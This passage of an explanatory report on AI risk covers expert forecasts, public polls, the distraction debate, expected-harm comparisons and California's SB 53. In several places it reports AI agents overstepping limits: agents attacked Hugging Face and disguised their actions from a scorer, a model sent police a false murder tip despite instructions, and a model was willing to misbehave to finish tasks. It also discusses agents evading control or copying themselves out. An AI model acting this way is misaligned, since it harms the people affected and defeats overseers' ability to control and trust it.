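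Anthropic's published assessments have been less alarming. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) judged the risk that its models' own actions would contribute substantially to a catastrophe "very low, but not fully negligible". In April 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview was sometimes willing to misbehave to complete a task, but that it didn't believe the model had dangerous, coherent goals of its own. The incidents of the following months mostly fit that description, but both assessments were made before them, by a company with an interest in the result.

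The incidents also suggest that a loss of control might not be sudden and obvious. OpenAI needed nine days to trace the attack to its own agents, even though Hugging Face had noticed the intrusion and announced it publicly. The false murder tip had no such victim to raise the alarm. Anthropic found it in its records on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), and the police learned of it only when the company told them in October. People would notice a blackout at once, but the agents that caused it might have been out of control for weeks.

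## Expert forecasts, public opinion and the charge of distraction

Researchers can't calculate the chance of an AI catastrophe by counting past ones, so they ask people to estimate it. The estimates range from almost 0% to almost 100%, and they depend a good deal on who answers and how researchers word the question.

### The 2023 survey of AI researchers

The most quoted figure, a 5% chance of extinction, comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). In October 2023 the researchers emailed about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues and offered them $50 to take part. 2,778 people, about 15%, did. Many of them estimated the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", but they saw different versions of the question.

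| What the question gave as the cause | Answers | Median | Mean | Range covered by the middle half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 19 points |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 19.9 points |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 29 points |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high numbers. In the bottom row, the median for losing control and humanity ending as a result is twice the median for AI advances ending humanity in any way. This is odd because losing control is only one of those ways, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. Perhaps naming a cause made the event easier to picture.

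The researchers' forecasts of AI progress were just as sensitive to wording. They gave AI a 50% chance of being able to outperform people at every task by 2047, but a 50% chance of being able to do every occupation only by 2116. Grace and colleagues also cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed almost a millionfold between two versions of the question. The estimates were much lower when people first saw the odds of other unlikely events.

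The survey still shows that the worry was not confined to a fringe. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. But the survey can't show whether the true risk is nearer 1% or 20%, and it predates most of the AI agents that people now worry about.

### Newer forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of over 300 AI experts, 60 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 1,400 members of the public. In May and June 2026 it asked them how likely AI was to directly cause a catastrophe that killed more than 10% of humanity within five years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert's answers depended heavily on how fast AI improves.

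| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best humans | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Optimists and pessimists agreed that fast progress is more dangerous because it leaves less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would push governments to act before one killed so many people.

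Experts and superforecasters thought smaller disasters quite likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the median member of the public gave 35%.

Forecasts like these can go out of date quickly. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert expected the best model at the end of the year to complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% reliability. Before that survey closed, METR had already measured a model at 3.1 hours. If experts are underestimating the speed of progress, the lower row of the table deserves more weight than they would give it.

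*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Queensland, is the broadest recent comparison of AI risks. It reports a survey of 272 experts from 37 countries in late 2025. The survey had three rounds, and 214 experts completed all three. After each round, the experts saw one another's anonymous answers and reasons and could revise their own. The researchers tracked invitations to 826 people, of whom 163 (20%) completed the survey. Other participants joined through a public form or professional networks.

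For each risk, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy and privacy. Assuming governments and companies took no new precautions, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of reaching that level. The highest average was 21.5% (95% confidence interval 17% to 26%), for AI with dangerous capabilities such as deception or cyberattack. The interval covers only uncertainty about the average, and individual experts disagreed far more, especially about how likely the worst outcomes were.

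These numbers are hard to reconcile with the forecasting panel's. Its median expert thought that if a disaster killing 50 people or costing $100 billion happened by 2050, there was a one-in-four chance it would happen by 2031. Combined with the 62%, that is roughly a 16% chance by 2031. Saeri and colleagues' experts gave a higher probability, over a slightly shorter period, to harm with a threshold of a million deaths, from just one category of risk. Part of the gap comes from comparing a mean with medians and from counting damage to democracy and privacy. Saeri and colleagues also asked experts to rate only the risks they specialise in, and acknowledge that specialists may be unusually worried about their own subject.

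### Who answers

The audience at a Harvard event on AI risk was an extreme case of self-selection, since people who think the idea is silly don't usually attend such events. Before the discussion began, audience members put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment at 50.5% on average, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

Discussion doesn't necessarily resolve disagreements about AI risk. The Forecasting Research Institute had 22 forecasters and experts who disagreed about the risk discuss it with one another. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics put it at 0.12%.

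Some of the disagreement may come from what people have read. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts knew little about the basic concepts of AI safety. Grace and colleagues found that researchers who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher estimates of that risk. Perhaps the arguments persuade people who study them, or perhaps only people who are already worried study them.

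### What experts expect from slow harm

Saeri and colleagues' list includes "overreliance and unsafe use", which covers emotional dependence on AI and weakened social ties. It ranked eighth when experts chose the three risks that worried them most, but twentieth by severity.

The severity scale probably explains part of this. It listed ten kinds of harm, including deaths, financial losses and damage to infrastructure, but not loneliness, compulsive use or lost skill. An expert who expected AI to leave a hundred million people lonelier had no obvious place to record that. The scale did not require harm to be sudden, so a product that killed as many people as cigarettes do would easily have counted as catastrophic.

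Experts expect some slow harm when asked about it directly. In the Forecasting Research Institute's spring survey, 68.4% of experts thought AI would make Americans worse at forming meaningful relationships over the next 20 years. So did 66.7% of the public and 50.9% of superforecasters. Yet most experts also expected AI to make people better at solving problems, and 57.5% thought its overall effect would be positive. Their answers don't show how large the damage to relationships would be.

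A few forecasts also cover slow harm to society. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert gives about a 25% chance that at least two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies will have become authoritarian by 2040.

### What the public fears

Americans are evidently more likely to say they are concerned about extinction from AI than to expect it or treat AI as a top voting issue. In September 2026, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) found that 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (Common Dreams, 2026) reported a somewhat lower figure. But *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that when another pollster surveyed 3,008 registered voters, only 27% said AI was likely to cause extinction, and 6% named AI as one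 of their two most important issues.

Wording doesn't always matter so much. In 2023 YouGov rewrote a question so that it no longer assumed AI could end humanity, and got almost the same result, with 46% at least somewhat concerned. Politics has since become a bigger influence. The share of concerned liberals has risen from 42% to 61%, while the share of concerned conservatives has stayed at about 45%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*.

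Everyday harms usually worry people more than catastrophe does. Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans and found that 64% feared job losses and 56% feared cognitive dependency, in which people lose the ability to think for themselves. Misinformation came third at 52%, according to The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs*. Cognitive dependency, a form of slow harm, is therefore among the public's most common fears about AI, though it concerns lost judgement more than attachment to a chatbot. Quinnipiac's respondents were also much more worried about people using AI to hurt others than about AI itself threatening humanity.

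### Dread, familiarity and events without precedent

People judge danger by more than expected deaths. *Perception of Risk* (1987), by the psychologist Paul Slovic, describes studies in which Americans rated 30 activities and technologies, including smoking, handguns and nuclear power. Two groups of laypeople, students and members of the League of Women Voters, ranked nuclear power as the riskiest, while experts ranked it twentieth. The same laypeople expected nuclear power to kill fewer people in an ordinary year than any other item, but they ranked it first because they were thinking about a year with a disaster.

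Slovic found that "dread" explained much of the pattern. Dread is high for hazards that seem uncontrollable, fatal and able to kill many people at once, and people generally treat such a hazard as worse than one that kills the same number a few at a time. An AI takeover has almost every feature that produces dread, while a chatbot habit has almost none, because people choose to use the product, usually enjoy it, and come to harm separately and out of sight. Dread could therefore lead the public, and probably experts too, to give sudden catastrophe more attention than its probability and size justify.

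Dread is sometimes justified, though, since nobody would be left to recover from extinction. Slovic also argued that a small accident can be an important warning if it involves a technology nobody fully understands. The attack on Hugging Face did little lasting damage, but people had good reason to be alarmed by what it revealed about agents.

Other habits of mind have the opposite effect. People tend to judge an event's likelihood by how easily they can recall examples, and nobody can recall an AI takeover. Someone who has asked a chatbot for recipes every day for three years may also find it hard to believe that a similar system could be dangerous. The same familiarity could keep people from noticing slow harm, because they often underestimate the risks of things they like. But Slovic's laypeople ranked smoking third or fourth out of 30 after the public had heard the medical evidence, so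 people can learn to take a familiar, slow danger seriously.

These biases don't cancel out neatly, and nobody has measured their combined effect on estimates of AI risk.

### The charge that extinction talk serves the industry

Some critics think the fear of catastrophe is useful to AI companies. Kayser-Bril (2026) argues this in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, written for AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated decision-making. Tobacco companies responded to evidence of harm by calling for more research. He argues that AI companies instead point to a much bigger future danger, which makes present harms look small and suggests that only the companies can control what they are building.

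His evidence is mostly about timing. In March 2023 Elon Musk and other executives signed a call to pause work on new language models, but none of them paused. Before then, official American and European papers on AI risk had dealt with proven problems such as discrimination. By September the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, was repeating the warning about extinction and praising the companies' voluntary rules. She later pushed to weaken the EU's AI law.

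That sequence is suggestive, but ChatGPT had come out a few months earlier and could have caused the alarm, the investment and the lobbying. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) makes a similar point about the claim that extinction talk drives hype. It adds that even if the talk did attract money to AI, someone would still have to show that this reduced work on present harms. Kayser-Bril himself doubts that executives coordinated the strategy. If they hoped to look like responsible guardians, it hasn't worked well on the public. Gallup (2026) found that 27% of Americans trust businesses to use AI responsibly, down from 31% a year earlier.

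The charge of distraction doesn't depend on bad faith, because people who sincerely fear catastrophe can still draw attention away from slower harms. The Boston ethicist complained in his Scientific American essay that fantasies of cataclysm "obscure these more subtle costs", by which he meant the loss of judgement and other skills.

### Testing the charge on readers

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested one part of the distraction charge in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They randomly assigned participants to read five news headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, or to read nothing. Participants then rated AI's capabilities, the likelihood of various outcomes and how much each outcome would matter.

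Reading about extinction risk did not, on the whole, make people less worried about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses, as it should have if extinction talk distracts people. The existential headlines raised people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They also raised the belief that AI could cause immediate harm, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, though the result in the third was not significant after correction for the number of tests. In every group, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

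The second experiment did give the critics some support. People who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance after correction. In the third experiment, which was larger, people who had read those headlines rated it 0.11 points higher, which could easily be due to chance. Hoes and Gilardi reasonably conclude that there is no consistent evidence of distraction.

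The experiments are good evidence of how people think just after reading a few headlines, but they can't show what years of such coverage would do. The rating scales also didn't make participants choose between the two dangers, since anyone could score both ten out of ten.

Institutions, however, have limited money and time. A foundation can't spend the same million dollars on both research into rogue agents and a study of teenagers and chatbots, and a parliamentary committee can hold only so many hearings. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) observes that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise, political agendas and regulators' attention. The experiments also don't cover lobbying, and a company could use fear of extinction to persuade legislators without changing public opinion. Since Kayser-Bril's argument is mainly about legislators, the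 experiments refute the popular version of the charge much better than they refute his.

### The opposite charge

People who fear catastrophe sometimes make the reverse complaint, that attention to everyday harm crowds out preparation for something far worse. In 2023 *Nature* urged people in an editorial to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The philosopher Huw Price replied in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) that people could worry about both kinds of risk, and about the connections between them. As his title suggests, he argued that the bar for taking a possible catastrophe seriously should be low when the catastrophe would be large.

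Direct evidence for this charge is even thinner. One group in Hoes and Gilardi's study read only about immediate harms, so the study could test whether such headlines lower concern about extinction, but their article concentrates on the effects of headlines about existential risk. Jain's poll shows that many voters who expect extinction give it little priority. However, those voters left AI as a whole out of their top two issues, so concern about everyday AI harms can't explain why they gave extinction low priority.

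A committee of Britain's House of Lords warned that exaggerated fears of apocalypse must not distract policymakers from nearer problems such as cyberattacks and disinformation, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. The committee also said that catastrophic risks could not be ruled out and that there were no early-warning indicators for them. A minister who remembered only the warning about distraction might never fund work on such indicators.

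The two worries may also reinforce each other. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* argues that they usually do, because someone who becomes anxious about one effect of AI tends to take others more seriously. The Future of Life Institute, which spent years warning about extinction, now also campaigns against chatbots' psychological effects. That could enlarge the coalition for regulating AI companies or leave fewer staff working on extinction risk.

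Researchers could find out more by counting grants, committee hearings and lobbying meetings on each kind of harm since 2022. The totals alone wouldn't show whether one kind draws attention away from the other, because attention to AI has grown so much that both could have gained anyway. A better test would follow a fixed resource, such as a regulator's staff hours, and see what officials working on one kind of harm dropped when they took up the other.

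## Comparing slow and sudden harm on one scale

A regulator with a fixed number of staff has to decide how many will work on each kind of harm. It could express both harms in the same unit and see which is larger, but the answer depends heavily on the probability of extinction, which nobody can measure.

### Expected harm and healthy years

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* lists four meanings of "risk": an unwanted event, its cause, its probability, and its probability multiplied by its consequences, which is expected harm. In Kasirzadeh's example, a language model gives wrong medical advice in 1% of consultations, and each mistake costs $500,000 in liability claims. The expected cost is $5,000 per consultation, although no single consultation costs that amount.

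Counting only deaths would leave out dependence and loneliness, so health researchers often use the disability-adjusted life year. WHO's *Disease burden, 2000–2021* (2024) defines one as the loss of the equivalent of one year of full health. Researchers add up the years people lose by dying early and the years they live in poor health, with each year of poor health multiplied by a weight between 0 (no loss) and 1 (as bad as death). For example, someone who dies 30 years early loses 30 healthy years, while someone who lives for ten years with a condition weighted at 0.1 loses one.

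### Extinction compared with smoking

Suppose there is a 1% chance per decade that AI kills all 8.2 billion people alive. The expected toll is then 82 million deaths per decade, or 8.2 million a year, slightly more than the over 7 million people tobacco kills each year.

The gap is wider when measured in healthy years of life. If the average person has 40 healthy years left, extinction would eliminate about 330 billion healthy years, so a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 means an expected loss of about 330 million a year. *Burden of 375 diseases and injuries, risk-attributable burden of 88 risk factors* (2025) attributes to smoking 5.8% of the 2.80 billion healthy years the world lost in 2023, or about 162 million. The expected loss from extinction is about twice as large because extinction would also kill children, while smoking mostly kills older people.

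The total for smoking has much stronger evidence behind it than the total for extinction. Researchers estimated smoking's share from death registers, surveys and decades of studies, with an uncertainty interval of 4.8% to 7.1%, whereas the 1% chance of extinction is an assumption. The timing also differs. Smoking kills millions of people every year, while the loss from extinction, if it happened, would fall in a single year.

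### Extinction compared with dependence on chatbots

Nobody has measured the total slow harm from AI, so the second comparison uses one possible part of it. It makes these assumptions:

1. 100 million people use relationship-seeking chatbots instead of cold, formal ones.
2. The number needed to harm is 23, as in the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, where "harm" meant wanting the chatbot more while liking it less. This gives about 4.3 million more people with that sign of dependence.
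3. Each of them loses 2% of a healthy year, or about a week, and the problem lasts all year.

The result is about 87,000 healthy years lost per year. Extinction would destroy 330 billion healthy years, so the two expected harms are equal when the yearly risk of extinction is about 1 in 4 million. At any higher risk, extinction has the larger expected harm. At the first example's risk of 1 in 1,000, it is nearly 4,000 times larger.

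The 2% is a guess, and the true figure could be zero, since the trial found no measurable effect of relationship-seeking on wellbeing. Estimates of gambling harm provide a rough check. *Benchmarking gambling screens to health-state utility* (Browne, Russell and colleagues, 2022) compared the health of Australian gamblers who reported harm from gambling with that of similar gamblers who didn't, adjusting for drinking, smoking, drug use and mental illness. Gamblers with low harm lost 2.0% of full health, those with moderate harm 6.2% and those with high harm 10.9%. The example therefore treats each affected chatbot user like a gambler with low harm. *Deriving disability weights for the Netherlands* puts the loss at 1.5% for an acute upper respiratory infection and 5.5% for mild neck pain.

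### Which inputs matter

Each row below changes the chatbot example in one way, except the last, which combines the largest changes.

| Change | Healthy years lost per year | Yearly extinction risk with equal expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87,000 | 1 in 3.8 million |
| Number needed to harm is 11, as for warm chatbots combined with personal topics | 182,000 | 1 in 1.8 million |
| Each person loses 10.9% of a healthy year, like a gambler with high harm | 474,000 | 1 in 690,000 |
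| Each person loses 16.2% | 704,000 | 1 in 470,000 |
| 1.2 billion users | 1.04 million | 1 in 310,000 |
| 1.2 billion users, a number needed to harm of 11 and a 16.2% loss | 17.7 million | 1 in 19,000 |

The 16.2% is the average disability weight for cannabis dependence in *The Global Epidemiology and Contribution of Cannabis Use and Dependence*, and it already counts about half of cases as having no disability. Applying it to everyone with an early sign of dependence on a chatbot would probably greatly overstate the harm.

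The trial's result only just reached statistical significance, so the number of extra people affected could plausibly range from almost none to about twice the estimated 4.3 million. If the problem lasted only a month, the total would fall to about 7,000 healthy years lost.

Rare deaths could matter as much as widespread mild dependence. Suppose the chatbots also caused one extra death a year for every 100,000 users, and each person who died lost 50 healthy years. These deaths would add 50,000 lost healthy years to the total, but they would be far too rare for any of the chatbot trials to detect.

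The chatbot total rises about 200-fold from the top row to the bottom. Experts' estimates of existential risk vary by a similar amount, even after long discussion. In the Forecasting Research Institute's discussion between sceptics and concerned experts, the sceptics estimated a risk of 0.12% by 2100, or about 1 in 60,000 a year, and the concerned group estimated 20%, or about 1 in 370 a year. If every existential catastrophe killed everyone, the expected annual loss would be about 5 million healthy years on the sceptics' estimate and almost 900 million on the concerned group's.

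So even with the sceptics' figure, the expected harm from extinction is about 60 times that of the original chatbot example. Only the table's most pessimistic row, at 17.7 million, exceeds that expected harm. But someone who put the yearly risk of extinction at one in a billion would calculate an expected loss of about 330 healthy years a year, and would worry much more about the chatbots.

In the chatbot example, the average user loses roughly 150 times less healthy life than the average tobacco user. WHO counts 1.2 billion tobacco users, about as many people as OpenAI says use ChatGPT each week. Dividing the 162 million healthy years lost to smoking each year among them gives about 0.135 years each, a rough average because some of the harm falls on people who have already quit. The average loss in the chatbot example is about 0.0009 years. Chatbots could still be as harmful as cigarettes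 for some users, but for the average user to be harmed that much, the effects would have to be far worse than any the trials have measured.

### Deciding by a probability nobody can measure

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor object to using such probabilities in policy. They describe three ways to justify a forecast. One is to count similar past events, as an insurer does with accidents among similar drivers, but no past event is similar enough to extinction by AI. Another is to extrapolate from a known relationship, as astronomers do when they use the relationship between asteroid size and frequency to estimate the chance of a large impact from thousands of small ones. Nobody has a comparable theory linking small AI incidents, such as a false tip on a police website, to human extinction.

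The third way is to trust a forecaster's judgement because of their record. Narayanan and Kapoor show how little that helps with very unlikely events. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same, except that they never give a probability below 1%. Under a common scoring rule, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to be 95% confident that the better forecaster would score higher. A forecaster who gives one-in-a-million dangers a 1% probability could therefore have an excellent record. They also argue that a government needs reasons it can explain to the public before it limits anyone's freedom, and that a number based on intuition is not such a reason.

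Suppose someone thinks the yearly risk is equally likely to be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a billion. The average is about 1 in 2,000, which they are sure is wrong. Bates makes a similar point in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* about estimates that span several orders of magnitude. The average is still the correct number for calculating expected harm, but it hides how much the person would gain by finding out which risk is real.

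Counting future generations makes the comparison depend even more on the unmeasured probability of extinction. If the population would otherwise have stayed at 8.2 billion for the next 10,000 years, extinction would eliminate 250 times as many healthy years as when only people alive today are counted. A yearly extinction risk of about 1 in 940 million would then be enough to equal the harm from the chatbots. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reaches a similar result with an economic model in which extinction risk grows over time but stays below a very low cap. A planner maximising welfare would still give up a substantial share of society's consumption to remove the risk, especially if the planner cared almost as much about the future as the present.

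In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley say this argument "overshoots" because it would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today for a tiny reduction in risk, so democratic governments can't use it as a guide. They argue that governments don't need it, because ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes than governments do now. Their approach still requires an estimate of the risk, but doesn't require multiplying it by thousands of years of future lives.

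A government that spends nothing on preventing loss of control of AI because nobody can measure the risk is acting as though the risk were negligible, and it has no better evidence for that than for a risk of 1%. An AI system might also prevent extinction by helping to stop a pandemic, and that possibility can count in favour of AI even though nobody can measure its probability either.

A more cautious approach is to guard against the worst outcome without weighing costs against benefits. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), in a discussion of international law, explains that the legal scholar Cass Sunstein asks regulators to choose the least costly way of achieving their aim when the damage could be catastrophic. Critics of AI regulation, by contrast, say that its costs in lost progress outweigh the remote dangers it might prevent. Sunstein's approach makes the exact probability of catastrophe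 less important, though regulators must still decide how much safety to aim for.

### What the totals leave out

Expected harm is the same however a loss is divided among people. The 87,000 healthy years lost in the chatbot example could be about a week from each of 4.3 million people or 50 years from each of about 1,700. Many people would consider the second worse.

A focus on the worst cases can also miss most of the harm. Browne and colleagues estimate that about two-thirds of the total gambling harm falls on people outside the most severely affected group, because there are so many of them. *The Evolution of Gambling-Related Harm Measurement* reports a warning that such estimates can count trivial regrets as harm if the threshold is low enough. On one of the two questionnaires that Browne and colleagues used, the mildest group had lost only 0.005 of full health, too little to distinguish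 from zero. Most of the 4.3 million chatbot users might also have lost nothing.

The totals don't show who is harmed or whether they had a choice. About 80% of tobacco users live in low- and middle-income countries, while most shareholders of the largest tobacco companies presumably don't. Chatbot users get something from a product they choose, although a fourteen-year-old's choice deserves less weight than an adult's. Extinction would also kill people who had never used AI and had no say in its development.

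Counting healthy years lost only partly captures whether a harm can be reversed. If a regulator waits for better evidence about chatbots, people lose some healthy years in the meantime, but the regulator can still act on what it learns, which would be impossible after extinction. The count omits this difference if it covers only people alive today, but if it includes every future generation, the difference outweighs everything else.

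Official figures may leave out some habit-forming harms. Gambling disorder is a recognised diagnosis, but *A framework for indirect elicitation of the public health impact* notes that the Global Burden of Disease study didn't evaluate it, although the study had several severity categories for alcohol use disorder.

Life-years are even less suitable for measuring lost autonomy. People living under what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment could stay healthy, and so lose no healthy years, even if they never regained their influence. Counting life-years would therefore show little or no harm from the outcome described in one of the main theories of how AI could ruin humanity's future.

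The two examples also assume that neither harm affects the other. Giving 100 million people warm chatbots could raise the yearly risk of extinction, for instance if it created a bloc of voters opposed to all AI regulation. An increase of 1 in 4 million would add as much expected harm as the dependence itself, and nobody could detect an increase that small or rule it out.

### What a given effort can prevent

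A regulator deciding whether to work on slow or sudden harm should consider how much harm its next million dollars would prevent. That amount is not always greater for the larger harm.

Suppose a rule against certain chatbot features halved the harm in the original example, saving about 43,500 years of healthy life annually. To save as many for the same money, a research programme on shutting down rogue agents would have to reduce the yearly risk of extinction by about 1 in 7.5 million. If the risk is 1 in 1,000 a year, that reduction would be tiny, and even mediocre research might achieve it. Researchers could test the chatbot rule in a trial, but nobody could check whether the research programme had reduced the risk, had no effect, or made things worse by giving developers false confidence.

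That makes it tempting to fund only work with measurable results. Smoking shows the benefit of measuring results. Between 2010 and 2023, the age-adjusted rate of healthy years lost to smoking fell by about 25%. The total hardly changed, because the world's population grew and aged. From the total alone, a health minister might have concluded that tobacco control had achieved nothing.

A government that funded only work with measurable results would never fund the prevention of an event that has not yet happened. It could instead look for intermediate results, such as whether engineers can stop an agent within minutes or whether a hospital can run for a week without its AI systems. These results show whether a particular safeguard works, though they don't give a probability of extinction.

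### Why incident records miss slow harm

Researchers often use public incident databases for data on AI harm. Aviation inspired one of these, the AI Incident Database, according to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025). Incident reporting works well for crashes, which happen at a particular time and place, but dependence on a chatbot has no single moment that someone could report.

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) quotes one incident database's definition of an incident as an alleged "harm or near harm event" that involves an AI system. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor with a broader definition that includes a "series of events". *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) notes that the two databases it used define an incident as a single event, and that one of them requires the event to be sudden.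 Harms that build up over time, such as a loss of critical thinking, are therefore unlikely to appear in those two databases.

Most entries also start with a news story. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which analyses 1,901 incidents, points out that databases built on media coverage miss unreported incidents and overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. Such databases would miss a teenager who gradually stops seeing his friends, because that doesn't make the news.

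Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, collected 1,331 reported incidents involving children. They classed 316 as sexualisation, including fake nude images of classmates, and 79 as addiction or compulsive use. They warn against concluding that sexualisation is the greater harm, because dependence builds up in private and rarely produces an incident to report. In one case, a fourteen-year-old died by suicide after months of talking to a Character.AI chatbot, and they recorded the harm as loss of life. If he had survived, his dependence on the chatbot would probably never have entered a database.

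The counts are best treated as a minimum, and they can't show how much slow harm is missing.

### Why a clean record says little about catastrophe

AI has not yet killed a large part of humanity, but that is weak evidence about whether it will. If the yearly risk of such a catastrophe had been 1 in 1,000 since ChatGPT came out four years ago, the chance of having none by now would have been 99.6%. With a yearly risk of 10%, it would still have been about 66%. At the usual 95% confidence level, four years without a catastrophe rule out only a yearly risk above about 53%. Ruling out a risk of 1 in 1,000 would take roughly 3,000 years without one.

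The record is even less informative than these figures suggest. The figures assume a constant risk, but for most of those years models could not have taken over a power grid. Also, anyone alive to look at the record will find no extinction in it, however high the risk was.

Smaller incidents, such as the attack on Hugging Face, are more useful than a count of catastrophes, which is still zero, because they show which steps towards a catastrophe have already happened.

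### Methods suited to each kind of harm

Researchers can study slow harm to users by following the same people for years, ideally from before they start using a chatbot. With consent, they could also check medical records, so that people who became too ill to answer a survey would still be counted. Companies could help by releasing new features to randomly chosen groups at different times, which would give researchers a comparison group for at least a few months.

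Developers can look for some of the harm before release. Jiao and colleagues recommend evaluating whole sessions instead of single replies. A tester could simulate a lonely user who returns every night for a month and check whether the chatbot ever encourages him to call a friend.

Monitoring is a poor method for a catastrophe that could be over before anyone analysed the data. Kasirzadeh suggests that scenarios and expert interviews are particularly useful where data are scarce. A team might start by imagining that an AI agent has copied itself out of an electricity company, then list everything that had to go wrong and look for a safeguard that would interrupt several such scenarios. For example, making sure engineers can still run the grid by hand would help against a rogue agent, an ordinary software fault and a human attacker. The main weakness of scenarios is that each added detail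 makes them seem more likely while actually making them less likely, so the team should use them to find weak points and not to estimate probabilities.

Safety margins help with dangers that a team didn't imagine. An engineer designs a bridge to carry more than the heaviest expected load because the estimate may be wrong. An AI company could similarly restrict a model's access well before tests suggested that it could escape. The margin would have to allow for delay. If a company took six months to install a safeguard, its models might be handling tasks three times as long by then, at the rate of progress METR measured.

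## How laws and company rules define the harm they cover

In autumn 2025, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two AI laws fourteen days apart. Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) deals with catastrophes, and Senate Bill 243 (SB 243) deals with companion chatbots. They overlap very little because legislators wrote them to address different harms. How a law defines harm matters because companies will mostly look for the harms it requires them to look for.

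### Fifty people in a single incident

SB 53 makes the largest AI developers publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, "arising from a single incident". The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; committing a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

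If an AI agent escaped its operators and shut down a power grid, killing sixty people over a weekend, the definition would cover it. The definition would not cover a chatbot that contributed to sixty suicides in a year, in sixty different homes, because those deaths, though more than fifty, would not come from a single incident. Nor would it cover a habit that killed as many people as smoking does. In Kasirzadeh's accumulative pathway, only the final shock could qualify, not the years of damage that made it fatal.

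The minimum size of disaster covered was negotiated. California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described an earlier draft that set the threshold at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

SB 53 covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The computing power used to train a model roughly indicates whether it could attack a power grid, but is a poor predictor of whether lonely people will grow attached to it. Chai Research used a model far weaker than today's to greatly lengthen its users' conversations. A model like that would probably fall outside SB 53, however many people used it.

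From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must consider each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and of the developers the law covers. It doesn't have to review the definition of catastrophic risk. Legislators can change that definition at any time, but no one is required to remind them to consider it.

### When a near miss must be reported

A developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

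Most of the incidents on SB 53's list of reportable incidents involve harm that has already happened. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring. This deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that a catastrophe has become materially more likely. The agents that broke into Hugging Face injured nobody, and the actions they disguised were aimed at an automated scorer during a hacking test, so lawyers could argue either way about whether SB 53 required a report. That is a serious weakness in a law meant to warn the government about loss of control.

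New York's legislators chose broader wording. *California’s AI safety law beats New York’s to finish line*, from San Francisco Public Press, reports that the September 2025 version of their bill covered incidents that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". A spokesman for the bill's author said this could include events that had not yet harmed anyone. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December, after agreeing to changes that brought it closer to California's law.

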